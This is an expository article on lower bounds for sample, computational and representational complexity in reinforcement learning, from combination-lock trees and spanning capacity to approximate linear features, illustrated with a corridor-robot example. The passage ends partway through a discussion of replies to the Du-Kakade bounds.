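# Why Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning Is Hard: Lower Bounds on Samples, Computation and Representation

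## What does it mean for a reinforcement-learning agent to generalise, and what makes that hard?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. Each time the agent acts, its environment changes and the agent receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Li (2025) counts superhuman play at Go, intricate robotic manipulation and the reasoning of large language models among the method's successes.

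An agent generalises if it does well in situations that its training did not contain. Many standard tests do not measure this. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that benchmarks such as the Atari video games score an agent in the same environment where it trained, and that the resulting agents can do badly after even slight changes. Better training methods may fix some of these failures, but others have a mathematical cause. Theorists have proved, in some cases under standard conjectures, that certain families of tasks require exponentially growing amounts of data or computation, whatever the learning method.

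### One task: a robot in a corridor

The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, suppose a robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a charging dock in cell 5. The robot starts in cell 3. Its state is the cell it occupies, and its actions are "left" and "right". One time in ten, its wheels slip and it stays where it is. It earns a reward of 1 for entering the dock, where it then stays, and earns nothing otherwise. The number of steps in an episode is the horizon, H, which is three here.

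A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or after each history if the policy has memory. "Always go right" is a policy. Its value function, V, gives the expected total reward from a state until the end of the episode. From cell 3 with three steps left, the robot docks unless the wheels slip at least twice, so V is 0.972. The function Q fixes the first action too. If the robot first tries to go left and only then follows the policy, it docks only when the wheels slip on that first step and grip on the next two, so Q for "left" is 0.081. A star marks the values of the best policy, and Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the recursion that ties them together:

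$$Q^{\star}_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\star}_{h+1}(s')\right], \qquad V^{\star}_h(s) = \max_a Q^{\star}_h(s,a).$$

Here *h* is the step, *r* is the expected immediate reward and *s′* is the next state. We compute the values backwards from the last step. With one step left, cell 4 is worth 0.9 and cell 3 is worth 0. With two steps left, cell 4 is worth 0.99 and cell 3 is worth 0.81. With three steps left, cell 3 is worth 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.972, the same value as before.

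A table can hold a value for each of five cells, but a robot that steers by camera meets more images than any table could hold, so it has to predict the value of states it has never visited. Learners usually do this with features, which map each state-action pair to a vector of *d* numbers, such as the distance to the dock and whether the action shortens it. The simplest predictor is a weighted sum of those numbers. Most guarantees then assume realisability, meaning that the class the learner searches contains the true value function, policy or model of the environment. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, call this assumption fragile and say that it rarely holds in practice. Theorists who drop it require only that the learner match the best policy in its class, however poor that policy may be.

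### New states and new tasks

An agent can generalise within one task or across tasks. Within one task, it has to cope with states it has not visited, as when a robot driving down a corridor to its dock receives a new camera image. Across tasks, it has to cope with a new Markov decision process (MDP), such as a corridor with the dock at the other end. Good features might let the robot handle every new camera image and still leave it driving the wrong way when the dock has moved.

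Theorists make the problem of new tasks precise by assuming that training and test MDPs are drawn from the same probability distribution, called the task distribution. Kirk and colleagues use a closely related model, the contextual MDP. A context, such as a game's level number, stays fixed for the whole episode and determines everything about the task except the available actions. If the agent does not observe the context, the collection of tasks becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the state and may need memory to behave well. Their main example is Procgen, a set of games from OpenAI with computer-generated levels. In the standard protocol, an agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps and is then tested on the full range of levels.

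The generalisation gap is the difference between an agent's average reward in training and in testing. A small gap is not enough to show that an agent generalises well, since a policy that acts at random does equally badly in both and has a gap of about zero. Kirk and colleagues also note that it is easy to design collections of tasks in which nothing learned on one helps with another. Any guarantee of generalisation therefore needs some assumption about what the tasks share.

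### Three goals for a new task

Suppose that the dock lies in cell 5 with probability 0.7 and in cell 1 with probability 0.3, and that the robot cannot see which. The best single policy is still "always go right", which earns 0.7 × 0.972, or about 0.68. That policy is optimal in expectation. A robot with the right policy for each corridor would earn 0.972 every time, and this higher standard is optimality in instance. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, write the two standards, up to an error ε, as

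$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim D}\left[V_M^{\pi^{\star}(D)} - V_M^{\pi}\right] \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{M\sim D}\left[V_M^{\pi^{\star}(M)} - V_M^{\pi}\right] \le \varepsilon,$$

where *D* is the task distribution and *M* a task drawn from it. Only the policy used for comparison changes: the best one for the distribution, π★(*D*), or the best one for the task at hand, π★(*M*). In the corridor the difference between them is worth 0.29 per episode. Supervised learning, which fits a predictor to labelled examples, only ever asks for optimality in expectation. Part of what makes reinforcement learning look so much harder is that people ask more of it, and Ye and colleagues prove that no policy fixed in advance can always reach optimality in instance.

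The remaining goal is fast learning. If the robot practises in the new corridor for *K* episodes, its regret is the reward it loses over those episodes compared with playing the best policy for that corridor throughout. Suppose the robot goes right until it has reached cell 5 once and, if it finds no dock there, always goes left after that. Its expected regret never exceeds 0.3, however large *K* is, compared with about 29 over a hundred episodes for the fixed policy "always go right". Earlier training helps because the robot can learn from it which end is more likely to have the dock, and try that end first. If it started with the less likely end, its expected regret could be as high as 0.7.

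The right goal depends on the deployment. Ye and colleagues point to robotics, where further training on the real machine has greatly improved policies trained in a simulator. Kirk and colleagues defend the stricter setting, which allows no further training, because agents often learn too slowly or too dangerously to be deployed untrained in the real world, and because a designer who audits a policy would have to repeat the audit after every update.

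### What the agent may ask of its environment

How much data an agent needs also depends on how it may collect the data. Theorists distinguish several forms of access, from weak to strong:

- **Online access.** Each episode starts at the initial state, and the agent reaches other states only by acting.
- **Local simulator.** The agent may also return to any state it has already visited.
- **Generative model.** The agent may name any state and action, visited or not, and receives a sampled reward and next state.
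- **Known transitions.** The agent has the probabilities themselves.

Someone with a generative model can imitate online access by starting at the initial state and querying one step after another, so any online algorithm also runs on a generative model, using H queries per episode. A lower bound proved for generative models therefore also holds online, up to that factor of H. But a lower bound for online learners may no longer hold once the designer builds a simulator. Jia and colleagues proved that this can happen, with a class of policies that needs few samples to learn from a generative model but more than any polynomial number of episodes online. The most worrying bounds are therefore those that hold even under strong access. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) proves one that holds even with a generative model, for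 methods that search directly among policies.

An agent that already knows its environment's transitions has nothing left to find out by experiment. It has only what Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, calls "computational ignorance". Classical work on MDPs assumed known transitions, as Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) recall in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, and chess and Go still fit that assumption.

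### Samples, computation and representation

A reinforcement-learning agent can be limited by samples, computation or representation. Samples are interactions with the environment or queries to a simulator, and a problem's sample complexity is the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy with high probability. Computation is the work of turning those samples into a policy. Representation is a limit when the policy, value function or model that the agent has to store is too complex for its architecture, which can happen even with unlimited data and computing time.

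A reinforcement-learning problem can require few samples and still be computationally hard. In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, Kane, Liu and colleagues (2022) proved that a modest number of samples is enough for one class of tasks, but that no computationally efficient algorithm exists for it unless a widely believed conjecture of complexity theory is false. Linear regression, the counterpart of that problem in supervised learning, requires few samples and little computation, as Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) note in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. In this literature, "efficient" often refers to samples alone, according to *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025).

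Similarly, a policy can be simple to represent even when its value function is very complex. In a long corridor where the floor is slippery to a different degree in every cell, the best policy is still the single instruction "go right", but its value function depends on the slipperiness of every cell between the robot and the dock. Jia and colleagues give this possibility as a reason to search for policies directly.

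For each resource, a problem is usually considered feasible if the amount needed grows polynomially and infeasible if it grows exponentially. The two kinds of growth can be hard to tell apart at horizon 10, where 10³ is 1,000 and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. By horizon 50, the polynomial is 125,000 (50³) and the exponential is about a million billion (2⁵⁰). A simulator playing a million episodes per second would need more than 35 years to play 2⁵⁰ episodes.

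### How to read a lower bound

A lower bound is a proof that every algorithm needs at least a stated amount of a resource on some problem in a class. That problem can differ from one algorithm to another. No single MDP requires every algorithm to use many samples, because a program that prints that MDP's best policy needs no data.

Many of the proofs construct several problems that generate nearly the same data but call for different actions. Chen and colleagues supply the standard tools. For example, a lever pays 1 with probability either 0.50 or 0.51. Their inequalities imply that after *n* pulls, any rule for telling the two cases apart errs with probability at least (1 − 0.01√(2*n*))/2 in at least one of them. Getting the error probability below a quarter in both cases therefore takes more than 1,250 pulls. If the probabilities differ by ε instead of 0.01, the required number of pulls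 grows as 1/ε², which is why that factor appears in so many bounds.

A lower-bound proof covers the worst problem in the class. It gives no information about the average problem or the ones engineers meet in practice. Jia and colleagues write that such results "do not necessarily spell doom", since supervised learning also has impossibility theorems and gets round them with structural assumptions. Li also studies measures of difficulty that depend on the environment and so can be far smaller than the worst case. A lower bound does rule out a guarantee for the whole class, so a designer who wants one has to add an assumption, obtain stronger access or settle for a weaker goal.

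### The log N yardstick

Whether a sample requirement counts as large depends on the comparison, and the natural comparison is supervised learning. Suppose there are *N* candidate predictors, and all examples come from one fixed distribution. Test every candidate on the same *n* examples. For errors between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean) puts the chance that one candidate's measured error is off by more than ε at no more than 2exp(−2*n*ε²). The chance that any of the *N* is off is at most *N* times that. To keep it below δ, it is enough to have

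$$n \ge \frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a thousand candidates require about 530 examples and a million require about 875, so adding many candidates requires relatively few extra examples. In *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, their notes on a lecture by Sham Kakade, Chaudhry and Ren attribute this to data reuse, since each example tests every candidate at once.

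An agent has no such fixed set of examples. Its own actions determine what it sees, and an episode in which it goes left gives it no information about what lies to the right. Kearns, Mansour and Ng explain in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* that episodes played under one policy may be of little use for judging another, because the two may soon choose different actions. If the agent instead tries each policy separately, the number of episodes grows with *N* itself. Trying a thousand policies for 530 episodes each takes 530,000 episodes, while a supervised learner needs only 530 examples. Krishnamurthy and colleagues name two difficulties behind this contrast with supervised learning. The first is exploration, since the agent has to go looking for its data. The second is error amplification. Which choice is good now depends on how well the agent will choose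 later, so a mistake about the end of the episode can lead to bad decisions at the beginning.

Kearns and colleagues found a way to reuse data across policies. With a generative model, they try both actions at the start, both again at each resulting state, and so on up to the horizon *H*. Every policy follows a path through the resulting tree, so a single tree tests all the policies, and the number of trees needed for *N* policies grows only with log *N*. But each tree has about 2^H nodes. An online agent can get a similar effect by acting at random and keeping, for each policy, the episodes in which its actions match the policy's choices. Chaudhry and Ren give the number of episodes needed as A^H log *N*/ε², up to a constant, where A is the number of actions. Without further assumptions, no method avoids the exponential factor, since the only reward may be at a single leaf of such a tree.

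## Why does a short list of candidates not make learning cheap?

In the simplest hard task, an agent picks one of A actions at each of H steps, and its choices trace a path down a tree with A^H leaves. One leaf gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. On the way down, the agent gets no information about which leaf has the reward.

Suppose the rewarded leaf is chosen uniformly at random. Until the agent reaches it, each episode returns zero and rules out at most one more leaf. After *n* episodes the agent has tried at most *n* leaves, so it has found the reward with probability at most *n*/A^H. If it must then commit to a policy, guessing an untried leaf raises its chance of success to at most (*n* + 1)/A^H. It therefore needs at least A^H/2 − 1 episodes to succeed with probability 1/2. These probabilities are averages over the possible leaves, so for every algorithm there is at least one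 placement of the reward where its chance of success is no higher than these bounds.

With four actions and 20 steps, the tree has 4²⁰ leaves, or about 1.1 × 10¹², and an even chance of finding the right one takes about 550 billion episodes. A robot that needs a minute per episode would take about a million years. A simulator that plays a million episodes per second would finish within a week, but with ten more steps it would need about 18,000 years. A generative model lets the agent query a leaf without playing through the earlier steps, but the count stays about the same because each query still tests only one leaf.

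The tree is hard partly because it has so many states. Jia and colleagues give the number of samples needed in the general worst case as min{A^H, *N*, SA}/ε², up to logarithmic factors and a factor of H, where *N* is the number of candidate policies and S the number of states. A task therefore needs few samples if it has few action sequences, few candidate policies or few state-action pairs. The five-cell corridor, stretched to 20 steps, has about a million action sequences but only 200 combinations of step, cell and action, so an agent that keeps a table can learn it quickly.

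### A trillion candidates

Even a trillion candidates are a short list by the standards of supervised learning. With *N* = 4²⁰ (about a trillion), ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the log *N* formula gives about 1,570 examples.

*PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) brought the tree argument into this literature, using only 2H states. Each step has a good state and a bad state, which look identical to the agent. One unknown action leads from each good state to the next good state, and any other action sends the agent to the bad states for the rest of the episode. At the end, the agent receives a reward of 1 with probability ½ + ε if it got every action right, and with probability ½ otherwise. The agent gets no information before this final reward, so it must find the one slightly better action sequence among A^H. Any algorithm needs at least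 about A^H/(72ε²) episodes to find it with probability above two thirds. For four actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, that is 1.5 trillion episodes, about a billion times the supervised figure.

The bound holds even though the list of candidates in this proof contains the best policy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also proved the same bound for a learner given a list of A^H value functions that includes the exact Q★.

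Under stronger assumptions, the number of episodes needed can grow with only the logarithm of the list's length. If Q★ depends only on the current observation and action, the list contains it, and transitions are deterministic, then an algorithm by Krishnamurthy and colleagues needs on the order of M A² H⁶ log *N*/ε³ episodes, where M is the number of hidden states per step. The chain of good and bad states violates the first assumption, since two states that look the same have different values. The guarantee is polynomial but can still be large. With two hidden states per step and the numbers above, it comes to about 6 × 10¹³ episodes before constants, which is more than the exponential lower bound. At 40 steps it is about 7 × 10¹⁵, which is far less than the exponential bound of 1.7 × 10²⁴.

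Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, proposed a broader condition, low Bellman rank. The Bellman rank is roughly the number of independent ways in which the candidates' predictions can fail across the situations the candidates lead to. When the rank is low, evidence from a few kinds of situation is enough to rule out the wrong candidates. The number of samples needed is then polynomial and does not depend on the number of distinct observations. Many well-studied settings have a low Bellman rank.

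### A list of possible environments

A designer could also give the agent complete models of the *N* environments it might face, which are more informative than value functions. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) studies this case for arbitrary environments, in which observations and rewards may depend on the whole history. It discounts rewards by a factor γ per step, giving an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), and counts the time steps at which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best one.

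Their algorithm keeps a set of models that still fit the evidence. It looks for the policy on which two surviving models disagree most about future reward. If they disagree by more than ε/4, the agent follows that policy for a while and compares the reward it collects with both predictions. It discards a model once the model's predictions have been too far off over many such trials. If the survivors roughly agree, the agent does what is best in one of them, which must then be nearly best in the true environment as well. The number of bad time steps is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, at most

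$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

The bound therefore grows about linearly in *N*. Going from a thousand models to a million multiplies it by at least a thousand, while a supervised learner would need less than twice as many examples. Lattimore and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. Their example is a lever problem with *N* actions, in which action *k* is slightly better than the others in environment *k*. Trying action 7 can confirm or rule out environment 7, but it doesn't help distinguish the remaining environments. The tree has the same structure, with one environment per leaf.

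The number of samples needed grows linearly with the length of the list in the worst case, but some lists require far fewer. For ordinary MDPs with finitely many states, the number of samples grows at most quadratically in the number of states, even though a list that approximates all such MDPs is exponentially long. This is possible because what the agent learns about the transitions from one state is evidence for or against a large share of the list at once.

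An infinite class of candidate environments can also be learnable. Lattimore and colleagues measure the distance between two environments by the largest difference in value that any policy can have in them after any history. If the class is compact under this distance, finitely many balls of radius ε cover it, and the number of balls replaces *N* in the bound. Without compactness, there is in general no finite bound. The class of all environments has none, because for any policy it contains an environment in which that policy makes errors infinitely often. The class of all computable environments has none either.

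They point out that, by their count, an agent makes no further mistakes once it walks into a trap, where every policy earns little forever. In some environment classes the algorithm with the lowest count would walk into such a trap, so a low count does not always indicate good behaviour.

### Lists of policies and their spanning capacity

Many learners carry neither models nor value functions, only a class of policies, such as everything that a given neural network can compute. A literally short list is no problem here, because the agent can try fifty policies one by one. For long lists, Jia and colleagues introduced a measure called the spanning capacity. Take an MDP with deterministic transitions and rewards, and count the state-action pairs that at least one policy in the class Π reaches at step *h*. The spanning capacity is the largest such count over all steps and all deterministic MDPs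 with the given states, actions and horizon:

$$\mathfrak{C}(\Pi) = \max_{h}\ \max_{M}\ \left|\{(s,a) : \text{some } \pi \in \Pi \text{ reaches } (s,a) \text{ at step } h \text{ in } M\}\right|.$$

Even a huge policy class can be limited to a few state-action pairs at each step of a deterministic MDP. Suppose there are 20 steps, a million possible states at each step, and two actions, 0 and 1. Each policy plays 1 in a single state of its own and 0 everywhere else, which makes 20 million policies. In any deterministic MDP, always playing 0 gives one path through 20 states. A policy in the class can leave this path only at its own state, and it plays 0 from then on. The class therefore follows at most 21 different paths, so it reaches at most 21 state-action pairs at the last step.

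Even a simple policy class can have a very large spanning capacity. In Li's example, the states form a binary search tree with numbered labels, and each policy has a threshold. The policy goes right in states whose label is below its threshold and left in all others. Supervised learning would be easy here because the learner would only have to find one number. With three steps, the agent starts at label 4, moves to 2 or 6, and then to 1, 3, 5 or 7. The thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 7.5 produce eight different searches, which end in eight different state-action pairs. Each further step doubles the count, so at 20 steps the spanning capacity is more than a million. Linear policies include such thresholds, so their capacity also grows exponentially with the number of steps.

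With a generative model, the spanning capacity nearly settles the number of samples *n* that the learner needs. Up to constants,

$$\frac{\mathfrak{C}(\Pi)}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\ \le\ n\ \le\ \frac{H\,\mathfrak{C}(\Pi)}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}.$$

The lower bound uses the deterministic MDP with the largest count, with the reward made slightly better at one of the pairs that the policies reach. Even if the learner knows all the transitions, it has to find that pair, and each query tests only one. The upper bound comes from pruning the trees of Kearns, Mansour and Ng. The learner queries only the branches that some policy in the class would take, so a tree needs at most H times the spanning capacity in queries. For the 20 million policies with one special state each, that is 420 queries per tree. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 4,100 trees are enough by Hoeffding's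 inequality. That makes 1.7 million queries, or fewer than one for every ten policies.

If the class contains the optimal policy and every decision matters, a learner with a simulator can do better. Mou, Wen and Chen (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with Policy Space Generalization*, assume that in every state the best action is worth at least Δ more than any other action the class allows. Their algorithm then needs about H·*d*·(1/Δ² + 1/ε) samples, where *d* is the eluder dimension of the class, which is the length of the longest sequence of decisions in which no decision is determined by the earlier ones. Suppose each policy picks a subset of 40 binary features and plays 1 when an odd number of the features in that subset are on. There are 2⁴⁰ such policies, about as many as the tree has leaves, but the eluder dimension is only 40. For thresholds on a line,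 the eluder dimension is infinite. The tree fails the assumption about Δ, because all actions are worth the same once the agent has left the rewarded path.

### Without a simulator

A small spanning capacity is no longer enough to keep the number of samples small when the agent learns online. Jia and colleagues prove this with a task made of 2^(2H) combination locks, where H is the number of steps in an episode. Each episode starts in a random lock. In a small fraction ε of the locks, the right sequence of actions gives a reward with probability ¾. In all other cases, the probability is ½. The construction also scrambles the states, so the agent cannot tell from its transitions whether it has made a mistake. With 20 steps there are about 1.1 × 10¹² locks, and an agent that plays a million episodes can expect less than one repeat visit. A simulator would let the agent return to the same lock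 and work out the combination.

For any whole number ℓ from 2 to H with 1/ε^ℓ at most 2^H, there is a policy class whose spanning capacity is at most of order H^(4ℓ+2) but which takes at least on the order of min{1/ε^ℓ, 2^(H/3)} episodes to learn. If ℓ grows like √H and ε shrinks like 2^(−√H), the number of episodes is exponential in H, while the capacity is at most 2^(O(√H log H)). No fixed polynomial in the capacity, the horizon and 1/ε can therefore bound the number of episodes needed. Learners with linear value functions face a similar gap between online and simulator access.

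The result applies only when the learner must be highly accurate. In Li's statement of the theorem, the permitted error is less than 1/(1600H) of the maximum reward, or one part in 32,000 for episodes of 20 steps. The theorem does not rule out learning to an accuracy of 0.1 from few samples. In 2025, Li left open whether ε^(−O(log 𝕮)) episodes always suffice for online learning, where 𝕮 is the spanning capacity.

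When transitions are deterministic, online learners match the generative-model bound, because every sampled tree would be the same. For random transitions, Jia and colleagues add a condition that they call the sunflower property. The class must have a small core of policies, and each remaining policy must have a short list of special states. Any stretch of that policy's behaviour that avoids its special states must be one that a core policy could also have produced. The agent can then evaluate the whole class from episodes played by the core policies, plus extra exploration from the special states that it reaches often. In the example with 20 million policies, a core of 21 is enough, where one policy always plays 0 and each of the others plays 1 in every state at a single step. If the core, the lists of special states and the spanning capacity are all small, the number of episodes needed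 is polynomial in their sizes and logarithmic in the number of policies.

### Environments that are easy to explore

Spanning capacity describes the worst environment for a policy class, but a given environment may be far easier. Coverability measures how hard that environment is for the class. At each step, every state-action pair has a highest probability with which any policy in the class reaches it. Coverability is the sum of these probabilities at the step where the sum is largest. If it is 2, then at each step a single data distribution gives every state-action pair at least half the probability that any policy in the class gives it.

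An agent that learns by searching among policies cannot exploit low coverability in general. In their 2025 work on environment access, Krishnamurthy and colleagues construct tasks with coverability 2 and 2^H candidate policies in which a learner with a generative model still needs exponentially many queries to come within ⅛ of the best policy. The proof covers deterministic algorithms that return a policy from the list. The tasks are again combination locks with a good and a bad hidden state at each step, but now the agent sees one of 2^H observations in a good state and one of 2^(2H) in a bad state. At 20 steps, an observation picked at random belongs to a good state about one time in a million. A distribution that covers the good states exists, but the agent has no quick way to find it. Learners that search among value functions can benefit from low coverability if they have a local simulator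 and their list contains Q★. The two results are compatible because the corresponding list of value functions in these tasks is so long that even the logarithm of its length is exponential.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that learning can still fail when the designer supplies the good distribution and lets the agent start episodes from it. The result again covers deterministic algorithms that return a listed policy, and it applies when the list need not contain the optimal one. They add decoy states that behave like the good ones until the last step, where the rewards are reversed. A quarter of the starts are good, a quarter are decoys and half are bad. The correct action sequence earns 1 from a good start, 0 from a decoy and ½ on average from a bad start. It therefore averages ½, as does every other fixed sequence, so the agent learns nothing from comparing them.

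The learner can tell good states from decoys if it also has a local simulator, which lets it return to observations it has already seen. It returns repeatedly to an observation from the last step to find which action leads to the most reward, then works backwards one step at a time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give an algorithm based on this idea for Block MDPs, in which each observation reveals one of a few hidden states through an unknown decoding function. Its sample complexity is polynomial in the number of hidden states, the number of actions and the horizon, and only logarithmic in the number of policies. Besides the simulator, the algorithm needs a starting distribution that gives every possible next state at least a fixed fraction of the probability with which any single action leads there.

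## Are approximately correct features enough to learn one task?

In a tree with a single rewarded leaf, a visit to one leaf gives the agent almost no information about the others. The usual remedy is to use features, a few numbers that describe each state. If every value is a weighted sum of these features, with the same weights everywhere, each visit helps the agent estimate the weights, which then determine all the values. In practice the weighted sum is usually slightly wrong. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that an agent may then still need exponentially many episodes, even if its features predict every value closely.

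### A billion nearly orthogonal vectors

The proof relies on how many nearly orthogonal vectors can fit in a space. Two vectors are orthogonal if their inner product, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, is zero. In *d* dimensions, at most *d* non-zero vectors can all be orthogonal to one another. But if the inner products between unit vectors only have to be within a small ε of zero, the number of vectors can be exponential in *d*.

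Random vectors are enough to show this. Draw two random vectors of length 1 in *d* dimensions. Their inner product is typically about 1/√*d*, and the chance that its size exceeds ε is at most exp(−*d*ε²/4) once *d*ε² is at least 6. A set of *n* vectors has fewer than *n*²/2 pairs. If *d* is at least 8 ln *n*/ε², each pair fails with probability at most 1/*n*², so the chance that any pair fails is below one half. Some set of *n* vectors must therefore work. In terms of the dimension, the number of vectors that fit is at least about

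$$n = \exp\left(\frac{d\,\varepsilon^2}{8}\right).$$

For 2³⁰ vectors (about a billion) and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 16,636 dimensions. A typical inner product in that many dimensions is only about 0.008, far below the limit of 0.1, which is why so many vectors can fit.

### Features that predict well and teach nothing

Du and colleagues give each state in the tree with one rewarded leaf its own vector from this nearly orthogonal set. The tree here has two actions, left and right, and H levels of states. The feature vector of a state-action pair is twice as long as the state's vector. The state's vector fills the first half for "left" and the second half for "right", and the other half is zero. With H = 30 and an error of 0.1, each state's vector has 16,636 entries, so the construction uses 2 × 16,636 = 33,272 features for a tree of about a billion states.

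These features predict every optimal value to within 0.1. At each level, one state-action pair lies on the path to the reward and has an optimal value of 1, while every other pair has a value of 0. The weights for that level can be the feature vector of the pair on the path. The prediction for that pair is then the vector's inner product with itself, which is 1. The prediction is 0 for pairs with the other action and at most 0.1 in size for the remaining pairs. The same method works for the values of any other policy, because those are also zero off the path. In general, the error is of order √(H/*d*).

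The same features are approximately correct for every possible position of the reward, so they don't help the agent find it. Suppose the agent visits a leaf and receives 0. Each unvisited leaf corresponds to a weight vector that predicts a value between −0.1 and 0.1 at the visited leaf, so an observation of 0 is consistent with all of them, and the agent has ruled out only one of the 2²⁹ leaves. Any algorithm needs at least (9/20) × 2³⁰ episodes in the worst case, or about 483 million, to return a policy within ½ of the best with probability 0.9. At horizon 60, the number of features only doubles, to 66,544, but the bound rises to about 5 × 10¹⁷ episodes.

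A feature vector of 33,272 dimensions is enough for every position of the reward only because the predictions may be off by up to 0.1. A fixed set of features that gave exact predictions for every position would need 2²⁹ dimensions, because the possible reward patterns over the 2²⁹ leaves are linearly independent. At an error of 0.1, the feature vector is longer than a table of the tree's states for horizons below 14.

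### Three theorems and what separates them from easier problems

Du and colleagues prove separate lower bounds for agents that represent values, a model of the environment, or a policy. Each bound applies to algorithms that succeed with probability 0.9.

| What a linear function of the features represents | Required closeness to the best policy | Episodes needed, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| The values of every policy, to within δ | ½ | min{S, 2^H, exp(*d*δ²/16)} |
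| Every transition probability and reward, to within δ | ½ | min{S, 2^H, exp(*d*δ²/16)} |
| The optimal policy, exactly and with a margin | ¼ | min{2^H, 2^*d*} |

S is the number of states. For networks with many features, the first bound applies even at small errors. With a million features and 30 steps, an error of about 0.018 is enough for the construction to work.

The theorem about models uses the same tree. It assumes only that each entry of the model is nearly right, which Du and colleagues acknowledge may be a weak condition. For example, if the next state is equally likely to be any of a billion states, a model that gives each of them probability zero is within a billionth of the truth on every entry, yet it is useless. If the sum of the errors over all next states is small, some algorithms can tolerate the error and need only polynomially many samples.

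The theorem about policies is the most pessimistic because its features are perfect. A linear policy scores each action by a weighted sum and takes the action with the higher score. In the original tree, a single feature is enough, equal to +1 for "left" and −1 for "right", because the sign of the weight at each level can encode the path to the reward. Du and colleagues make the problem look even easier by adding smaller rewards. Always going left earns ½, each right turn reduces the reward by 1/(2H), and one special leaf earns 1 instead. Every state now has a unique best action, and at each level that action is "left" in all states or in all but one. Their features let a flat boundary separate any one state from all the others by some distance, called the margin. A margin can sharply reduce the number of examples needed in supervised learning, but it makes no difference here, because an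 agent that misses the special leaf earns at most ½ and any leaf might be the special one.

All three bounds hold even if the agent knows every transition probability and lacks only the rewards, so the difficulty cannot come from having to explore unknown dynamics. The bounds also apply to richer function classes, such as neural networks that can represent every linear function of the features, because these satisfy the same assumptions.

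Combined with known positive results, the theorems give four exponential separations, one of which concerns expert demonstrations. Wen and Van Roy showed in 2013 that, when transitions and rewards are deterministic, an agent needs only polynomially many episodes if Q★ is exactly linear in the features. A small error in the features can therefore raise the number of episodes needed from polynomial to exponential. The same result separates linear values from linear policies. Exactly linear optimal values always yield an exactly linear optimal policy, but a learner that is promised only the linear policy may need exponentially many episodes. Another separation is between reinforcement learning and supervised learning. With a horizon of one, finding a linear policy amounts to learning one linear classifier, which takes polynomially many examples. With H steps, the agent has to learn H classifiers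 in sequence, and the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with H.

### The wrong distribution

Du and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the agent not knowing which data distribution it should fit, rather than to the fitting step itself. Under their assumptions, a learner can fit well on any fixed distribution from polynomially many samples.

Suppose the agent in the 30-level tree fits its predictor to leaves drawn at random. A predictor that always outputs 0 is useless for finding the reward, even though its mean squared error is only about one in 537 million. Its error would be large under a distribution concentrated on the rewarded leaf, but the agent would have to find that leaf first. This is also why some policy search methods have polynomial guarantees when the designer supplies a starting distribution that covers the states a good policy visits.

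*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* explains that when no function in the class is exactly right, least-squares regression can amplify the error by the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an input is in use than in training. If training visits leaves at random and the learned predictor is then used on a policy that always visits one leaf, that ratio is 2²⁹.

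Some experimental evidence supports the diagnosis. Chaudhry and Ren describe work by Wang and colleagues (2021), who took features from neural networks trained to evaluate a policy and used them to estimate the policy's value from a fixed dataset. In one test, on a simulated walking robot called Walker2d, the estimates were best with a million samples from the policy itself and became substantially worse when episodes of random behaviour were added. An equal mix of policy and random data was enough to make estimates worse in these experiments. Because the learner could not choose its own actions, this is evidence about distribution mismatch and only indirectly about the tree.

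### How accurate is accurate enough?

Two replies appeared within weeks. Both studied a bandit problem, a one-step task in which the agent picks an action and sees its reward. Once the agent knows the transitions, the tree reduces to a bandit problem with one action per leaf.

Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, point out that the features in the hard example do not depend on the reward, so they cannot help an agent find it. Whether features help depends on the error ε multiplied by √*d*. With *k* actions, uninformative features of the kind above exist when ε√*d* is at least √(8 ln *k*). If ε√*d* is at most 1/100, an agent can find an action within ¼ of the best in a number of trials close to linear in *d*. Enough random features can approximate anything to within a moderate error, but a few features can achieve a very small error only if they contain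 information about the reward.

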